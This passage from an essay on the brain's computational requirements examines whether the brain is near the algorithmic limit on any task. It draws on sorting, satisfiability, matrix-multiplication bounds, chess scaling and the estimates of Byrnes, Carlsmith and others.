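minimum compute ≥ sB/k.

Suppose B is 10^15 FLOP/s and the task occupies half the brain, so the brain spends 5 × 10^14 on it. If k is 10, the floor is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If k is 100, it is 5 × 10^12. The floor moves in step with B:

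| B, in FLOP/s | Floor if s = 0.5 and k = 10 | Floor if s = 0.5 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^10 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 |

If "a substantial portion" means a tenth of the brain, every floor in the table is five times lower.

The inequality holds only if B is the computing power used by the brain's algorithm, not the computing power needed to simulate the parts that carry it out. A V100 has about 21 billion transistors and runs at about 1.5 billion cycles per second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle would put its computing power at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With s = 1 and k = 10, the inequality would then imply that some of the chip's work needs at least 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, although the chip does all of it with 10^14. Similarly, the seven-layer network that imitates a single cortical cell implies 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s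 for the brain, and using that figure as B could give a mistaken minimum of 10^19 FLOP/s or more.

An upper bound is therefore the wrong value to use for B. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 is an amount he thinks is probably enough, so it is a cautious upper bound, but using it to estimate a lower bound could make that bound too high. If the brain's algorithm needs only 10^13, the figures of 5 × 10^12 and 5 × 10^13 are a hundred times too high. Keeping the larger B and including the excess in k would put k at 1,000 to 10,000, and Christiano's guess of 10 to 100 would no longer apply.

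It isn't obvious what the brain's algorithm is, because we can describe a brain, like a computer chip, at several levels. Engineers built the V100 chip around arithmetic operations, so that is the natural level at which to count its FLOPs. Nobody knows whether the brain has a corresponding level or, if it does, whether that level is synapses, dendritic branches or whole groups of neurons.

### Sorting

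Christiano supported his claim by analogy with a computer from the 1960s. He expects that many of the algorithms it ran, such as those for sorting, were close to optimally efficient.

Sorting is one of the few tasks for which a short argument proves a minimum amount of work. A list of n different names can arrive in n! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to n), and a program that sorts by comparing names has to find out which order it has. Each comparison of two names has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. The program therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons, which is roughly n log2 n for long lists. For 1,024 names, this comes to 8,770 comparisons.

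Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. It sorts 1,024 names in at most 9,217 comparisons, about 5 per cent above the lower bound. Insertion sort, which places each name in turn by working along the names already sorted, averages about 262,000 comparisons, or 30 times the lower bound. That ratio rises quickly as lists grow, reaching roughly 14,000 for about a million names.

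The floor applies only to programs that learn about the list by comparing pairs. A program that sorts exam marks from 0 to 100 can count how many times each mark occurs, without comparing any two. But any program must read every item at least once, and merge sort makes only about nine comparisons per item on a list of 1,024. Merge sort is therefore within about a factor of ten of any possible method, so it is still a good example of an algorithm near the limit.

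The analogy with the brain is weaker. A computer of that period usually had one processor, so the running program used nearly all of its computing power. A near-optimal sorting program therefore satisfied Christiano's condition about resources automatically. In a brain, different regions do different work at the same time, so a near-optimal method might use only a small part of the brain.

### Satisfiability after the exponential-time hypotheses

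Christiano's other example was satisfiability, where he relied on the consensus described earlier about the worst formulas. If that consensus is right, a method that looks terrible can be near-optimal among methods that must work on all inputs.

In 3-SAT, the best-known version of the problem, each rule mentions at most three variables, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off ...". Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under ETH, there is a fixed number c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the minimum number of steps. Under the strong exponential-time hypothesis (SETH), the time needed approaches the full 2^n as the rules are allowed to mention more variables. SETH is closer than ETH to what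 Christiano described.

Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately released algorithms that refute them. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the result has been formalized in the proof checker Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, states that for rules of any fixed length, the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is at most a constant times n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

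Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle of three switches. One rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the other requires at least one of switches 2 and 3 to be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The total then follows the straight line 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits into two independent parts. The first has three valid settings and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Working back from that value to T = 0 with the slope of −2 gives the true count of 5. In large formulas the rules share so many variables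 that splitting them creates much extra work.

That extra work outweighs the saving at any realistic size. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof of OpenAI's main bound. For formulas with a bounded number of rules per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement on trying every setting only when the number of variables and rules, written in binary, is more than a billion digits long. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm behind that bound just tries every setting for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and rules. Anthropic's algorithm does better on sparse formulas. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it and found that, with one rule per variable, it could overtake the best earlier methods at about 2^420 rules, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms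 in the observable universe.

The refutations don't change the computing power needed for any human task, because no brain will ever encounter such a formula. They do make expert consensus weaker evidence. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds assumed ETH. Most of these bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. The hypothesis closest to Christiano's wording, that no algorithm does substantially better than 2^n when the rules can be of any length, is also still open, so he may still be right about satisfiability in general.

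For formulas with short rules, methods much faster than trying every setting were known long before 2026. A randomised algorithm called PPSZ solves 3-SAT in roughly 1.31^n steps, ignoring smaller factors. With 100 variables that is about 5 × 10^11 steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every setting. Trying every setting is therefore an example of a near-optimal method only for formulas with long rules, and even there the claim rests on a conjecture.

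### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a better test, because mathematicians now know how fast the number of operations grows with matrix size in the best possible method. An n-by-n matrix is a square table of numbers, and multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. The exponent in the best possible method was unknown until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Many researchers had expected 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had already constructed an explicit method whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4.

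The schoolbook method therefore uses n^3 / n^2.25 = n^0.75 times as many operations as necessary, ignoring constants. This factor reaches 100, the edge of Christiano's range, at n = 464. It is 1,000 at n = 10,000 and about 32,000 at n = 1,000,000.

OpenAI's proof shows that at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions are needed for any n of 2 or more, which is about 500,000 at n = 464. An earlier result by Markus Bläser, that about 2.5n^2 multiplications are necessary, gives a slightly higher minimum at this size, about 540,000. The new bound has a smaller constant, so it overtakes Bläser's only above n = 625. At n = 464, the schoolbook method takes 100 million multiplications and Strassen's method about 40 million. The schoolbook method therefore takes somewhere between 2.5 and just under 190 times as many multiplications as the best possible method at this size. Maier expects no change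 in practical computing.

For matrices a few hundred wide, the most obvious algorithm is at worst a little outside Christiano's range and may be well inside it, but for very large matrices it is far from optimal. The proof limits the gap at n = 1,000,000 to a factor of about 32,000, whereas an exponent of 2 would have allowed a factor of about a million. Whether an ordinary algorithm is near-optimal therefore depends heavily on the size of the problem, and some of the brain's problems are big. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If the brain's way of seeing took n^0.75 times as much computation as the best method, with n as the number of fibres, k would be about 32,000 and the floor at B = 10^15 would fall to about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

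Neurons may escape this inefficiency. In the simplest model, a layer of n neurons with n inputs each multiplies a matrix of synaptic weights by a list of incoming signals. This takes n^2 multiplications, and any method that works for all possible weights must at least read all n^2 of them, so the ordinary method is already about as good as possible. Fast matrix multiplication saves work only when many lists of signals are available at once, but a person crossing a road has to deal with the scene as it arrives. This argument takes the weights as given, so it leaves open whether a much smaller matrix could do the same task.

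The examples compare as follows. Each floor in the table is for the kind of step in the same row.

| Problem | Method | Steps taken | Proved floor | Method's excess, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 1,024 names | Merge sort | 9,217 comparisons | 8,770 | 1.05 times |
| Sort 1,024 names | Insertion sort | about 262,000 comparisons on average | 8,770 | 30 times |
| Multiply two 464-by-464 matrices | Schoolbook | 10^8 multiplications | about 5.4 × 10^5 | 190 times |
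| Solve 3-SAT with 100 variables | Try every setting | up to 10^30 settings | no useful floor | unknown, but at least 10^18 times |

Ordinary algorithms for well-understood problems are sometimes close to the limit, and Christiano's argument requires nothing more of them. But people chose these algorithms after studying the problems and built computers to carry them out directly, while the brain has neither advantage when it sorts or multiplies.

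### A near-optimal number of steps at an enormous price

On a 1960s computer, one comparison took a few machine operations, so a program that made few comparisons also used few operations. A person following the same method can use far more operations per comparison. Sorting a shuffled pack of 52 cards takes at least 226 comparisons in the worst case. If someone comes close to that number, makes one comparison per second and uses half of a brain whose B is 10^15 FLOP/s, the sort takes nearly four minutes and about 10^17 FLOP.

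A computer would also need to read the cards. If it used 10^10 FLOP per card, about as much as ResNet-152 uses to classify a picture, reading the pack would take 5 × 10^11 FLOP, and sorting it would add very little. So k is at least 200,000 for this task, even though the person's choice of comparisons was nearly perfect. The task can support a floor of at most about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

This undercuts the use of satisfiability as a model for human thought. Someone who works through a formula setting by setting may try close to the fewest settings possible, but they spend seconds of brain activity on each check, which takes a computer a few dozen operations. If a task of the kind Christiano has in mind exists, it is more likely to be one that the brain performs directly, such as seeing, controlling the body or understanding speech. It could also be a problem that people solve mostly by trained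 intuition. Moravec's guess that Kasparov's brain was 1/30 efficient at chess would put chess within Christiano's range, but only as long as no program plays as well with much less computation.

### Whether any one task uses enough of the brain

Tasks that the brain performs directly tend to have their own regions, which makes it more plausible that the brain's method is near-optimal but harder to establish a high floor. Suppose a small circuit that locates sounds makes up a thousandth of the brain and is within a factor of 3 of the best possible method. If B is 10^15 FLOP/s, this circuit gives a floor of about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Half the brain would give a higher floor, 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, even at an efficiency of 1 in 1,000.

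One reply is to combine tasks. The minimum is for a machine that does one task at a time, but a single task can have several parts. For example, people can drive through traffic while holding a conversation and listening for a siren. If the brain does each part near-optimally in a different region, the combined task might satisfy both of Christiano's conditions.

This reply works only if doing the parts together takes at least about as much computation as doing them separately, which isn't always true. For example, multiplying a 464-by-464 matrix of weights by 464 lists of signals, one list at a time, takes 100 million multiplications, but Strassen's method can process all the lists together with 40 million. Tasks as different as steering and talking can share less computation than lists that go through the same weights, so the reply is still somewhat persuasive. But both tasks use vision,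 memory and knowledge of the world, and a well-designed program might do that common work once where the brain does it several times.

### Contrived tasks

We can also invent a task that uses the whole brain, such as giving exactly the answer a particular person would give to some question. That person's brain does this perfectly by definition, while a machine would have to predict what that brain would do. If the only way to predict it is to run through everything the brain does, k is close to 1 and the floor is close to B.

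Carlsmith excludes from the task set anything particular to the brain's biology. It is unclear whether this excludes self-prediction, since its input and output are ordinary words. But self-prediction doesn't necessarily require much computing power, because a wasteful process can be easy to predict when its result doesn't depend on the waste. For example, the clerk described earlier finds a name by reading an alphabetical list from the top, but the entry the clerk will point to can be predicted with the faster method of repeatedly halving the list. The time the clerk will take can then be worked out from the name's position.

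People also don't answer the same question identically twice, probably in part because of noise in the brain. It could therefore be fair to require only that a machine's answers resemble a person's about as closely as the person's own answers resemble each other. Much of what makes one person's answers distinctive is presumably stored knowledge, such as names, places, old arguments and favourite phrases. A machine would need plenty of memory to store this knowledge, but it might need few operations to retrieve the relevant part.

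One could contrive harder tasks, for instance by asking for a response that depends in some arbitrary way on as many synapses as possible. The more synapses such a task depends on, the less reason anyone has to care about it. Christiano specified useful performance, and someone who wants to know how much computing power a scientist's or a carer's work requires could leave out self-prediction. The minimum for the remaining tasks might be far lower. Anyone who uses a minimum that depends on contrived tasks should say that it is the minimum for imitating a person.

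### Slow and noisy parts

Neurons operate on a scale of milliseconds. If each step takes about five milliseconds, a person who recognises a picture in half a second has time for only about 100 sequential steps. The brain must therefore run a great many operations in parallel, and methods with few sequential steps can need more operations in total.

Sorting shows how many more comparisons a machine may need when it has little time. With enough processors, it could compare every pair in a list of 1,024 names simultaneously, then place each name by counting how many come before it. This takes a single round of comparisons but nearly 524,000 comparisons in total, about 57 times as many as merge sort needs. If the machine has time for 55 rounds, it can use a fixed arrangement of comparisons called a bitonic network, which needs 28,160, or about three times as many as merge sort. At least for this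 problem, allowing a modest number of rounds removes most of the extra comparisons.

Noise could be a larger source of inefficiency. If neurons have independent errors, averaging four of them halves the error, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth. A computer can hold the same value in one 8-bit number. If the brain regularly uses 100 neurons where one precise number would do, its methods have a k of about 100, the full factor Christiano allows, before counting any inefficiency in the methods themselves.

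An overhead of this sort especially weakens his argument from numbers, because having many tasks helps only when inefficiencies differ from one task to another. Suppose that one task in 1,000 meets both conditions, independently of the others. The chance that none of 5,000 tasks qualifies is then below 1 per cent. But all the brain's tasks run on the same kind of neuron. If unreliable hardware makes every method use at least 1,000 times as much computation as necessary, no task qualifies, however many there are.

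Christiano could answer that B should exclude this overhead because it comes from the brain's parts, not its algorithm. If 100 neurons represent one number, B should count them as one. That would reduce both k and B a hundredfold, so the floor of sB/k would stay the same. The answer therefore defends the claim that the brain's algorithm is efficient, but not a floor based on one or more operations for every spike through a synapse.

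### Memory, and the shortage of proofs

A program can also avoid operations by looking up precomputed results. The minimum excludes programs that need an unrealistic amount of memory, but a realistic amount can still save many operations. Tables that cover every chess position with seven or fewer pieces take up less than 20 terabytes, and a program that uses them plays those positions perfectly with hardly any calculation. The brain's memory, as estimated earlier, could hold these tables several times over. Building them took an enormous amount of computation, but none of it counts towards the minimum. Proving a lower limit for a human task therefore requires showing that no table of that size would help.

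Such proofs are scarce even for simple problems. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) noted that researchers had not fully solved the multiplication of 3-by-3 matrices. OpenAI's general lower bound for that case is only 6 multiplications, while the schoolbook method uses 27. Fortnow points out that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through n cities, take roughly 2^n time, but nobody has proved that a faster algorithm is impossible.

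Expert opinion is an unreliable guide to how efficient the best algorithm for a task can be. Within two months in 2026, experts turned out to have been too pessimistic about the best algorithm for 3-SAT and too optimistic about the best one for matrix multiplication. Both problems have exact definitions and have been studied for decades. Tasks such as recognising a friend or following a conversation don't even have an agreed definition, so any value of k for them is much more of a guess.

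For a task like vision, one can establish little more than the computation needed to read the input. By Moravec's figures, the retina has a million fibres that each send a signal ten times a second. If any signal might matter, a program has to examine about 10^7 of them per second for each eye. If B is 10^15, Christiano's claim would put the minimum at 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s or higher. That is more than five orders of magnitude above the figure for reading the input, and the difference rests on judgement about how good the brain's methods are.

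## The case that far less computing power would do

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, is much less impressed by the brain's methods and regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative ceiling on what a machine as capable as a person would need. In January 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that one RTX 4090, then a top gaming graphics card, would be enough to run such a machine at human speed. The card performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He required the machine to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but assumed that engineers had already spent about three years making the software efficient. At the time, the median of 108 forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus for a machine with human-level abilities was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 3,000 times Byrnes's ceiling.

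Byrnes starts from the usual count of spikes through synapses and lowers it. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the cortical cells with thousands of synapses each are not typical neurons, and he thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. He allows one FLOP for each, since much of what dendrites do may be simple logic, such as responding only when two inputs arrive together. He would then divide by something like 100, to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning methods could write them directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. Byrnes doesn't justify the figure of 100, but his ceiling of 10^14 doesn't depend on it.

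The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further. In a discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take a hundred years or a thousand. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with poorer fine motor control. A 75 MHz Pentium, a common processor in 1995, executes at most 1.5 × 10^8 instructions per second, roughly a millionth of Byrnes's ceiling.

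Byrnes knew of no written argument for either of Yudkowsky's figures, and eyesight is a problem for both. By Moravec's figures, a program that examined every signal from both eyes would have to read 2 × 10^7 of them per second. Intel's 286 ran at no more than about 12.5 million cycles per second, so it couldn't read them all. The Pentium could, but it would have only about seven instructions for each, whereas Moravec allowed 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement. Yudkowsky's 1995 computer would therefore need a way of seeing that took much less computation than Moravec's, or would have to ignore most of the image.

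Byrnes estimated the computing power needed for scientific ability, and Yudkowsky estimated what general intelligence would need. A machine could have either without being able to perform every task that a brain can, so neither figure is quite an estimate of the minimum defined here.

### Counting parts

One reason to expect a lower figure is that a count of parts can greatly overstate what a machine does, as the earlier count of a V100's transistors did. With Carlsmith's rounded figures, one FLOP for every transistor at every tick of the clock comes to

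2 × 10^10 transistors × 10^9 cycles per second = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

That is 2 × 10^5 times the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip performs. Much of the excess arises because a single 32-bit multiplication takes more than 20,000 transistors. Simulating a chip's parts is just as wasteful in practice. Carlsmith cites a simulation of every transistor in the MOS 6502 that ran at about 1,000 chip cycles per second on a computer running at about a billion cycles per second, so the computer used about a million of its own cycles for each cycle of the chip.

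If brain-based estimates were too high by the same factor as the V100 count, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would fall to between 5 × 10^7 and 5 × 10^11, but there is no particular reason to expect the same factor. Synapses have smaller working parts, such as ion channels and proteins, so they may correspond to something much larger than a transistor. Carlsmith adds that a model built at the wrong level might not do the brain's tasks at all, in which case the count could be too low.

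Small nervous systems are more informative, because researchers sometimes know what a circuit is for. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produce rhythms that control muscles. Modelling them all with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would take about 4 × 10^7 FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate the rhythms without modelling neurons, which would presumably take only a handful of operations per beat. The rhythm also seems to depend little on the exact biology. When Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced similar behaviour. A locust neuron that helps the animal dodge approaching objects seems to use the elaborate biophysics of its dendrites and cell body to take a logarithm, add and multiply, which a computer can do in a few steps.

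Eve Marder, an expert on the stomach circuit, told Carlsmith that the circuit's biological mechanisms also help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computer models can't do. A program that produced only a steady rhythm would take little computing power partly because it did less than the real circuit.

### Many neurons, few variables

The brain may also do the same work many times over. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a great many neurons represent each variable, probably because individual neurons are too unreliable. A digital chip is reliable enough that it could store each variable once.

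Recordings from living animals support this view. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) describe evidence that about ten variables can capture the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Anyone who knew their values could work out roughly what each neuron was doing.

How much computation this would save depends on how often neurons fire. An invented network of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each needs 10^6 FLOP/s if each input delivers one spike per second and each spike takes one FLOP. If ten variables, each depending on all ten, replaced the network, one update would take about 100 multiplications and 100 additions, so 100 updates per second would take 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s, a fiftieth as much. At 0.1 spikes per second, the saving is only a factor of five. At that rate, the replacement would take more computation than the neurons if the variables needed updating every millisecond. The example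 leaves out signals from other parts of the brain.

Another difficulty is that laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks. Ten variables may describe what a network does during one of them, but other variables could matter in other situations. A small number of variables also does not necessarily mean little computation. Meister put various human motor outputs at only 10 to 40 bits per second, but a short output can require a long calculation. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long. Splitting it into its prime factors took the equivalent of about 900 years on one processor core.

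Carlsmith thinks redundancy could make the necessary computing power much lower than an estimate based on counting synapses. He finds it plausible that even a fairly brain-like model could work with less than 10^13 FLOP/s, and said he would investigate this first if he had more time.

### The limits on evolution

The brain evolved under limits that largely don't apply to computers. It has to fit inside a skull, run on very little power, grow from a single cell and maintain itself. Moravec put the information in the human genome at about 10^10 bits, far too little to specify 10^14 connections one by one. The brain must therefore follow general rules as it grows and learn much of the rest. A programmer can design each part separately, or discard a bad design and start again. Moravec suspected that animals are stuck with chemical signalling between neurons, a primitive mechanism whose basic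 form appears even in bacteria.

But some of these limits discourage waste. Spikes use a lot of energy, so an animal that could do the same job with fewer of them would have an advantage. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, also said that evolution tends to add complexity, and that there are good reasons for the accumulated complexity.

The slowness of neurons is a more convincing source of waste. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow signals between neurons. If he is right, a machine with fast hardware could leave out most of what the cerebellum does. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80 per cent of the brain's total. Yet a very small number of people are born without one, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, if at all, though other researchers dispute some of these reports.

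People can lose even more brain tissue and keep many of their abilities. Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) studied 71 patients who had one half of the brain removed or disconnected (a hemispherectomy) to treat severe epilepsy. They report the change in IQ for 53 of the patients, and it was less than 15 points in 34 of them. However, the diseased half may have been contributing little before the operation, so these patients don't show that a healthy half is unnecessary.

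People without a cerebellum often have poor control of their movements, and some have severe cognitive impairments. Carlsmith suspects that tasks such as neurosurgery and calligraphy depend on the cerebellum, and he expects that some tasks need most of the brain. In any case, leaving out parts of the brain would lower an estimate only modestly. The cerebellum makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy, and removing even half of the brain's computation would only halve the estimate.

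### Arithmetic and chess

The brain is clearly inefficient at some tasks. Suppose someone takes 20 seconds to multiply 47 by 86 in their head, using a tenth of their brain's computing power, and that the whole brain can perform 10^15 FLOP/s. Their brain then uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP on a problem that a computer solves with one multiplication. A computer that had to read the problem from a page would need many more operations, but nearly all of them would be for vision.

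Chess once seemed a better test of intelligence. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) dates the first computer of world-champion class to 11 May 1997, when Garry Kasparov resigned the last of six games against Deep Blue. That machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 specialized chess chips, but later software needed much less computing power to play at that level.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a writer who posts as hippke tested the chess program Stockfish 8 while progressively reducing the number of positions it could examine. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on the Elo scale of playing strength with 68 million instructions per second, which a home computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor could provide in 1994.

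A year later, hippke revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The new estimate used the number of positions that old computers could examine per second, instead of general measures of processor speed, and put Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1997. These are some of the measured ratings:

| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
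| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 |

Playing at Kasparov's level therefore requires examining between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined about 6,200 per second, so it would need 11 to 22 seconds per move, much less than a player usually has in a championship game. The 1997 date may be too late, although hippke warned that speeds for old machines could be wrong by a factor of a few. The ratings also come from games between programs, so they are only indirect evidence about matches against people.

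These results suggest that Moravec's guess of 1 in 30 for Kasparov's efficiency was far too high. If Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain is right, the 2020 measurement implies an efficiency of at most 1 in 1.5 million, or 1 in 150,000 if Kasparov used only a tenth of his brain. Even if chess needed ten times as much computation as hippke first found, the gap would still be far larger than the factor of 10 to 100 in Christiano's claim about near-optimal tasks.

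The result doesn't depend entirely on Stockfish's method. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, using about twice as much computation as Stockfish needed for that level. Memory is a more important qualification. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke said the experiment gave Stockfish one gigabyte, which a 486 could have used but hardly anyone had at the time.

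Evolution never selected people for chess or arithmetic, but animals' eyes and limbs have been under selection for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain may be far more efficient at seeing and moving. Science, like chess and arithmetic, is far too recent to have influenced the brain's evolution much, so this argument gives no reason to expect the brain to be efficient at it.

### A crow's intelligence, designed for science

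Christiano suggested that science, too, might take surprisingly little computation. In a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said it was conceivable that an intelligence only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete humans "pretty badly" at those tasks. Crows have between one and two billion neurons, about 1 to 2 per cent as many as people. If computing power is proportional to neuron count, and a person's is 10^15 FLOP/s, a crow's is about 10^13 to 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

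Christiano reasoned from chess. He said a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" could play it much better than a person, and the chess measurements roughly support this. A honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike at each synapse, its brain would perform 10^8 to 10^9 FLOP/s, about as much as a home computer of the mid-1990s. Christiano thought science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he didn't know how much better, so his remark about crows describes a possibility he took seriously rather than an estimate.

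Christiano is also the main source of the argument that the brain is near the algorithmic limit on at least one task. The two views are compatible, because the most demanding task alone sets the minimum. If some combination of seeing and moving takes 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the minimum is the same whether science takes 10^12 or 10^10. Examples like chess therefore can't establish a low minimum unless they include the hardest task. Yudkowsky's remark about motor control allows for the same possibility. If a 286 could do everything except fine movement, fine movement would set a minimum higher than a 286 can provide.

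Redundancy and overcounting challenge a high estimate of the minimum computing power more than the example of chess does, because they could affect every task at once. Byrnes relies mainly on arguments of this sort, and only slightly on the argument that the brain isn't adapted to science.

Someone interested only in science could still use a low figure for it, however high the minimum for the whole task set.

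### Learning with a large brain, working with a small one

A brain has to learn most of its skills, and learning them may take more machinery than using them. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that the brain might have so many neurons and synapses because they make it more likely to find a solution while learning. Similarly, engineers often get better results by training a large neural network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. If brains are like this, a program that already had an adult's skills could be much smaller than the brain that learned them.

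For tasks that include learning, however, the minimum depends on how much more efficiently a machine could learn than people do. If someone spends a year learning to read Finnish and uses a tenth of a 10^15 FLOP/s brain to do it, the learning takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A program that learned equally well from the same lessons with a thousandth of the computation would need only 10^11 FLOP/s over that year.

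Human learning could probably be more efficient. People forget much of what they study, can't copy a skill from someone else's brain, and learn to read with a brain that evolved before writing. Byrnes adds that the brain's learning settings are probably not the best ones for science. None of these points shows whether the possible improvement is a factor of ten or a million, and most of them concern evolutionarily recent skills.

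Comparisons with existing software don't establish the minimum either. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, estimated that the brain's language areas perform 10^21 to 10^22 operations in about 30 years, whereas training GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, took 3 × 10^23 operations and nearly a thousand times as much text. GPT-3 therefore learned less efficiently than a person does, but we can infer little from that about the best possible learner. Cannell also pointed out that a larger network can learn from less data. Brains have many synapses and little time to gather experience, so some of their apparent excess capacity may be what lets them learn quickly. A machine limited to the same experience might need that capacity too.

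### Whether one graphics card is enough

A gaming card would also need enough memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, equivalent to remembering 100 bits every second for 25 years. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also acknowledged that he had been careless about the difference between the information a brain uses and the storage capacity it needs. A learner may have to track a vast number of possibilities, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. He left his odds for the RTX 4090 unchanged.

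An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 10^12 bytes per second, so it could hold 10 gigabytes and read all of it 100 times a second. The higher figure of 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit, and reading it once would take a tenth of a second even at the card's full speed. Byrnes replies that most memories are dormant at any moment. People often need a hint before they remember something, which would be strange if they searched their whole memory with every thought.

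Even the higher figure is only about a hundredth of a bit per synapse, far below the 4.7 bits that a synapse may be able to store. The brain's storage therefore looks highly redundant, but removing that redundancy wouldn't necessarily save as much computation as memory. Byrnes points out that the part of the cortex that first processes images has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which probably has to learn to detect edges separately. A program could store one edge detector and use it everywhere. This would reduce the memory needed by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but the program would still have to apply the detector to every part of the image.

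Cannell objects that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on dense arithmetic, in which nearly every number in a large table matters. The brain's connections are sparse, so a table of them would be mostly zeros. He estimates that running a brain model with 10^14 synapses this way would require processing at least 10^15 entries 100 times a second, or 10^17 operations per second. Even if the card skipped the zeros, it would have to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second from memory, which is as much as 100 of these cards can deliver together.

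This is a strong objection to running a synapse-by-synapse model on one card, but a weak objection to the claim that the minimum is 10^14 FLOP/s or less. That minimum is for a machine with enough memory and bandwidth, and the best program would not have to multiply by zero. Byrnes adds that a program needn't represent each neuron separately. It could, for example, replace a pattern of active neurons with a serial number.

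Cannell's other objection is that saving memory can increase computation. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to work out what is at any one point. With a million parameters, that takes at least a million operations. Looking up the same point in a larger store organised as a tree could take about 20 steps. Byrnes doubts that the brain's size saves it much computation, partly because he estimates that GPT-3 accomplishes more per FLOP than the brain's language areas. If Cannell is right, though, a machine with as much memory as the brain could need fewer FLOP/s than one limited to a gaming card's memory. That would count against Byrnes's choice of hardware but make a low minimum in FLOP/s more plausible.

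## The case that the brain is near the physical limits of its hardware

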